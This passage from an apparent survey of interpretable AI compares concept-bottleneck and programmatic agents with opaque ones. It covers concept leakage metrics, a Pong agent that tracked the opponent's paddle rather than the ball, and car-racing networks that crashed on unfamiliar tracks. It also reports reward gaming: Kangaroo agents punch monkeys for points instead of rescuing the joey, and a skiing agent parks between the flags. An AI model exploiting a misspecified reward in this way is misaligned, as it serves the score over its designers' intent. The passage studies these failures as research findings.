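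Rounding every score to yes or no would stop this particular leak, but Mahinpei and colleagues concluded that leakage might still persist, and that making the concepts uncorrelated does not fully prevent it either. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls leakage the most fundamental drawback of models trained on concept labels. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding as an ad hoc fix.

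Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed measuring leakage with information theory. *CBM-Bench* (2026) gives the score for one concept as

leakage = max(0, I(c, y)/H(y) − I(c\*, y)/H(y))

Here y is the right answer, c is the model's score for the concept and c\* is the concept's true value. H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is how much of that uncertainty c or c\* removes. In the bird example, the true concept removes none of the uncertainty and the model's score removes all of it, so the leakage is 1, the maximum.

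In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a single training run of a standard bottleneck model had an average leakage of 0.052. Two designs that were more elaborate leaked about twice as much, at 0.098 and 0.108. An energy-based design scored only 0.002 because it predicted the answer from the image and not from its concepts. The leakage score is a proxy, and a model can score well on it when its concepts play no part in the answer.

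A different test for leakage scrambles the concepts, so that their names no longer mean anything, and checks whether the model still answers correctly. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that one popular design, whose concepts need no human labels, leaked strongly, while the paper's own model showed no sign of leakage.

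A model without leakage can't do its task well if the list of concepts omits something the task requires. Some designs add an openly declared side channel for the missing information, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues in favour of some leakage.

### The Pong agent that ignored the ball

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built readable agents to play Pong and eight other Atari games. In Pong, two paddles bat a ball back and forth, and the first player to reach 21 points wins. Each agent starts with a list of the objects on the screen, computes relations between them, such as distances and speeds, and uses a decision tree to choose an action. The tree is a readable copy of a small neural network that the researchers trained first. The researchers took the objects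 from the game's memory almost without error, so the concept names were accurate and any fault had to come from how an agent used the concepts.

The tree for Pong suggested that the agent chose its moves by comparing the heights of the two paddles, and largely ignored the ball. The researchers found that the opponent is programmed to follow the ball with a small delay. During random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were 99.6% correlated. The ball also flickers, which may have made the paddle a more reliable guide.

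To check this explanation, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The readable agent's score fell to the level of random play, and so did the scores of opaque agents that learned from the screen image. The opaque agents had the same fault, but the usual way of inspecting them, mapping the pixels that mattered most, had not revealed it. Those maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible.

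The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents, which could play whether or not the opponent was visible. The change did not lower their score in the normal game.

| Player | Average winning margin in normal Pong |
|---|---|
| Readable agent, opponent included | 17.2 |
| Readable agent, opponent removed | 17.5 |
| Opaque agent | 16.4 |
| Human | 14.6 |
| Random play | −20.7 |

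This is some of the best evidence for the diagnostic claim, because researchers found the fault by reading the tree while the agent's scores still looked excellent. Hiding the opponent would have exposed the same fault in an opaque agent, but the researchers got the idea from reading the tree. The result also counts against the causal claim, because the readable agent had learned the same wrong rule.

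### The same bad reward for both kinds of agent

Delfosse and colleagues also tested both kinds of agent in a game with a misspecified reward. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys. But punching monkeys earns more points than climbing, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch.

Neither kind of agent completed the level. The opaque one averaged 790 points and the readable one 2,777, close to the human average of 3,035, so in this comparison the readable agent earned more points from the faulty reward. Each agent's average comes from only three training runs, and the readable agent's scores varied widely. When the researchers added a reward for moving towards the joey, the readable agent completed the level every time and averaged 4,050 points.

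The researchers' own rewards could go wrong too. In a skiing game, they rewarded a readable agent for its position relative to the next pair of flags, hoping it would ski between them. It stopped between the flags and stayed there, much like the hypothetical Soar robot that waits beside an object instead of picking it up. Adding a reward for speed solved the problem.

Later comparisons of readable and opaque agents mostly leave the reward unchanged and alter the game the agents play. No later study seems to have trained both kinds of agent on the same deliberately misspecified reward and counted how often each exploited it.

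In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues did this for 17 games. They used variations from a collection that *HackAtari* (2024) introduced to expose wrongly learned goals. Most made a game easier or changed only its appearance. One version of Kangaroo removed the monkeys and falling coconuts, so the mother could walk safely to her joey. The average score of one standard opaque agent fell from 13,525 to 0, which suggests that the agent had never learned to go to the joey.

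In another variation, the Pong opponent stands still after returning the ball. Five of the six opaque agents went from winning to losing heavily, including one whose margin fell from 18 to −15. The sixth, IMPALA, only dropped from 9 to 6, so opaque agents don't necessarily depend on the opponent's paddle. In a separate study of 15 games, people scored higher on 13 of the modified versions than on the originals.

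Across all the games, the readable agents built by Delfosse and colleagues lost the least, about 20% of their score. This gives some support to the weaker causal claim that readable systems fail less often. But these agents received a list of objects while most of the opaque ones received pixels, and changing a paddle's colour makes little difference to an agent that only uses its position. Most changes to how a game worked still caused large drops in score for every agent that used objects, readable or not.

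*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a case much like the maze with the green door. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner and a patch of lava never moved. Researchers could tell from the readable decision tree that the agent had not learned to look for the goal. When they moved the goal or the lava, the agent got stuck, as did opaque agents.

### Readable programs that drove more slowly

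Several earlier studies had found a clear advantage for readable programs. For example, *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reported that neural networks crashed significantly more often than readable programs on unfamiliar tracks in a car-racing simulator. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs were safer because they drove more slowly.

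The original reward was the car's speed along the track, minus penalties for moving sideways and straying from the centre. Rajabpour and colleagues halved the weight on speed and trained new networks. The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds. The percentages show what share of the networks that learned to complete their training track also finished an unfamiliar one.

| Track | Readable program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
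|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

With the original reward, the networks were faster than the programs on the training tracks but crashed on all the others. With the cautious reward, most of them finished. Rajabpour and colleagues concluded that networks optimise their reward better than programs do, so a reward that encourages too much speed harms their performance more. They suspect that the programs would crash too if a search found faster ones. Even with the cautious reward, only 13 of 30 networks learned to complete the first training track, and only 4 of 15 the second.

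A difference in input explained another apparent advantage of the programs. In a set of grid puzzles, programs that learned on small grids had done better than networks on grids of 100 by 100 squares. But the programs received only the neighbouring squares as input, while some of the networks received the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same narrow input, plus a record of its last action. It solved four of the five large puzzles perfectly, compared with two for the programs.

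Their parking test had a more mixed result. When the gap between parked cars got tighter, the networks' average success rate fell from 86% to 18%, but it was still slightly higher than the programs', which fell from 26% to 16%. However, 2 of the 30 programs succeeded from all 100 starting positions in the tighter gap, and none of the 15 networks did.

Programs had a clear advantage in a large maze with few walls. A language model wrote a program that used breadth-first search, a standard method that keeps a queue of squares to explore, and the program solved mazes of both sizes perfectly. The networks scored about 0.1 out of 1 even on the small maze they trained on. The program came from a single run, and its method assumes that the agent can jump between distant squares. The advantage doesn't depend on anyone reading the program. It comes from the programming language, which makes it easy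 to write a queue, something neural networks struggle to learn.
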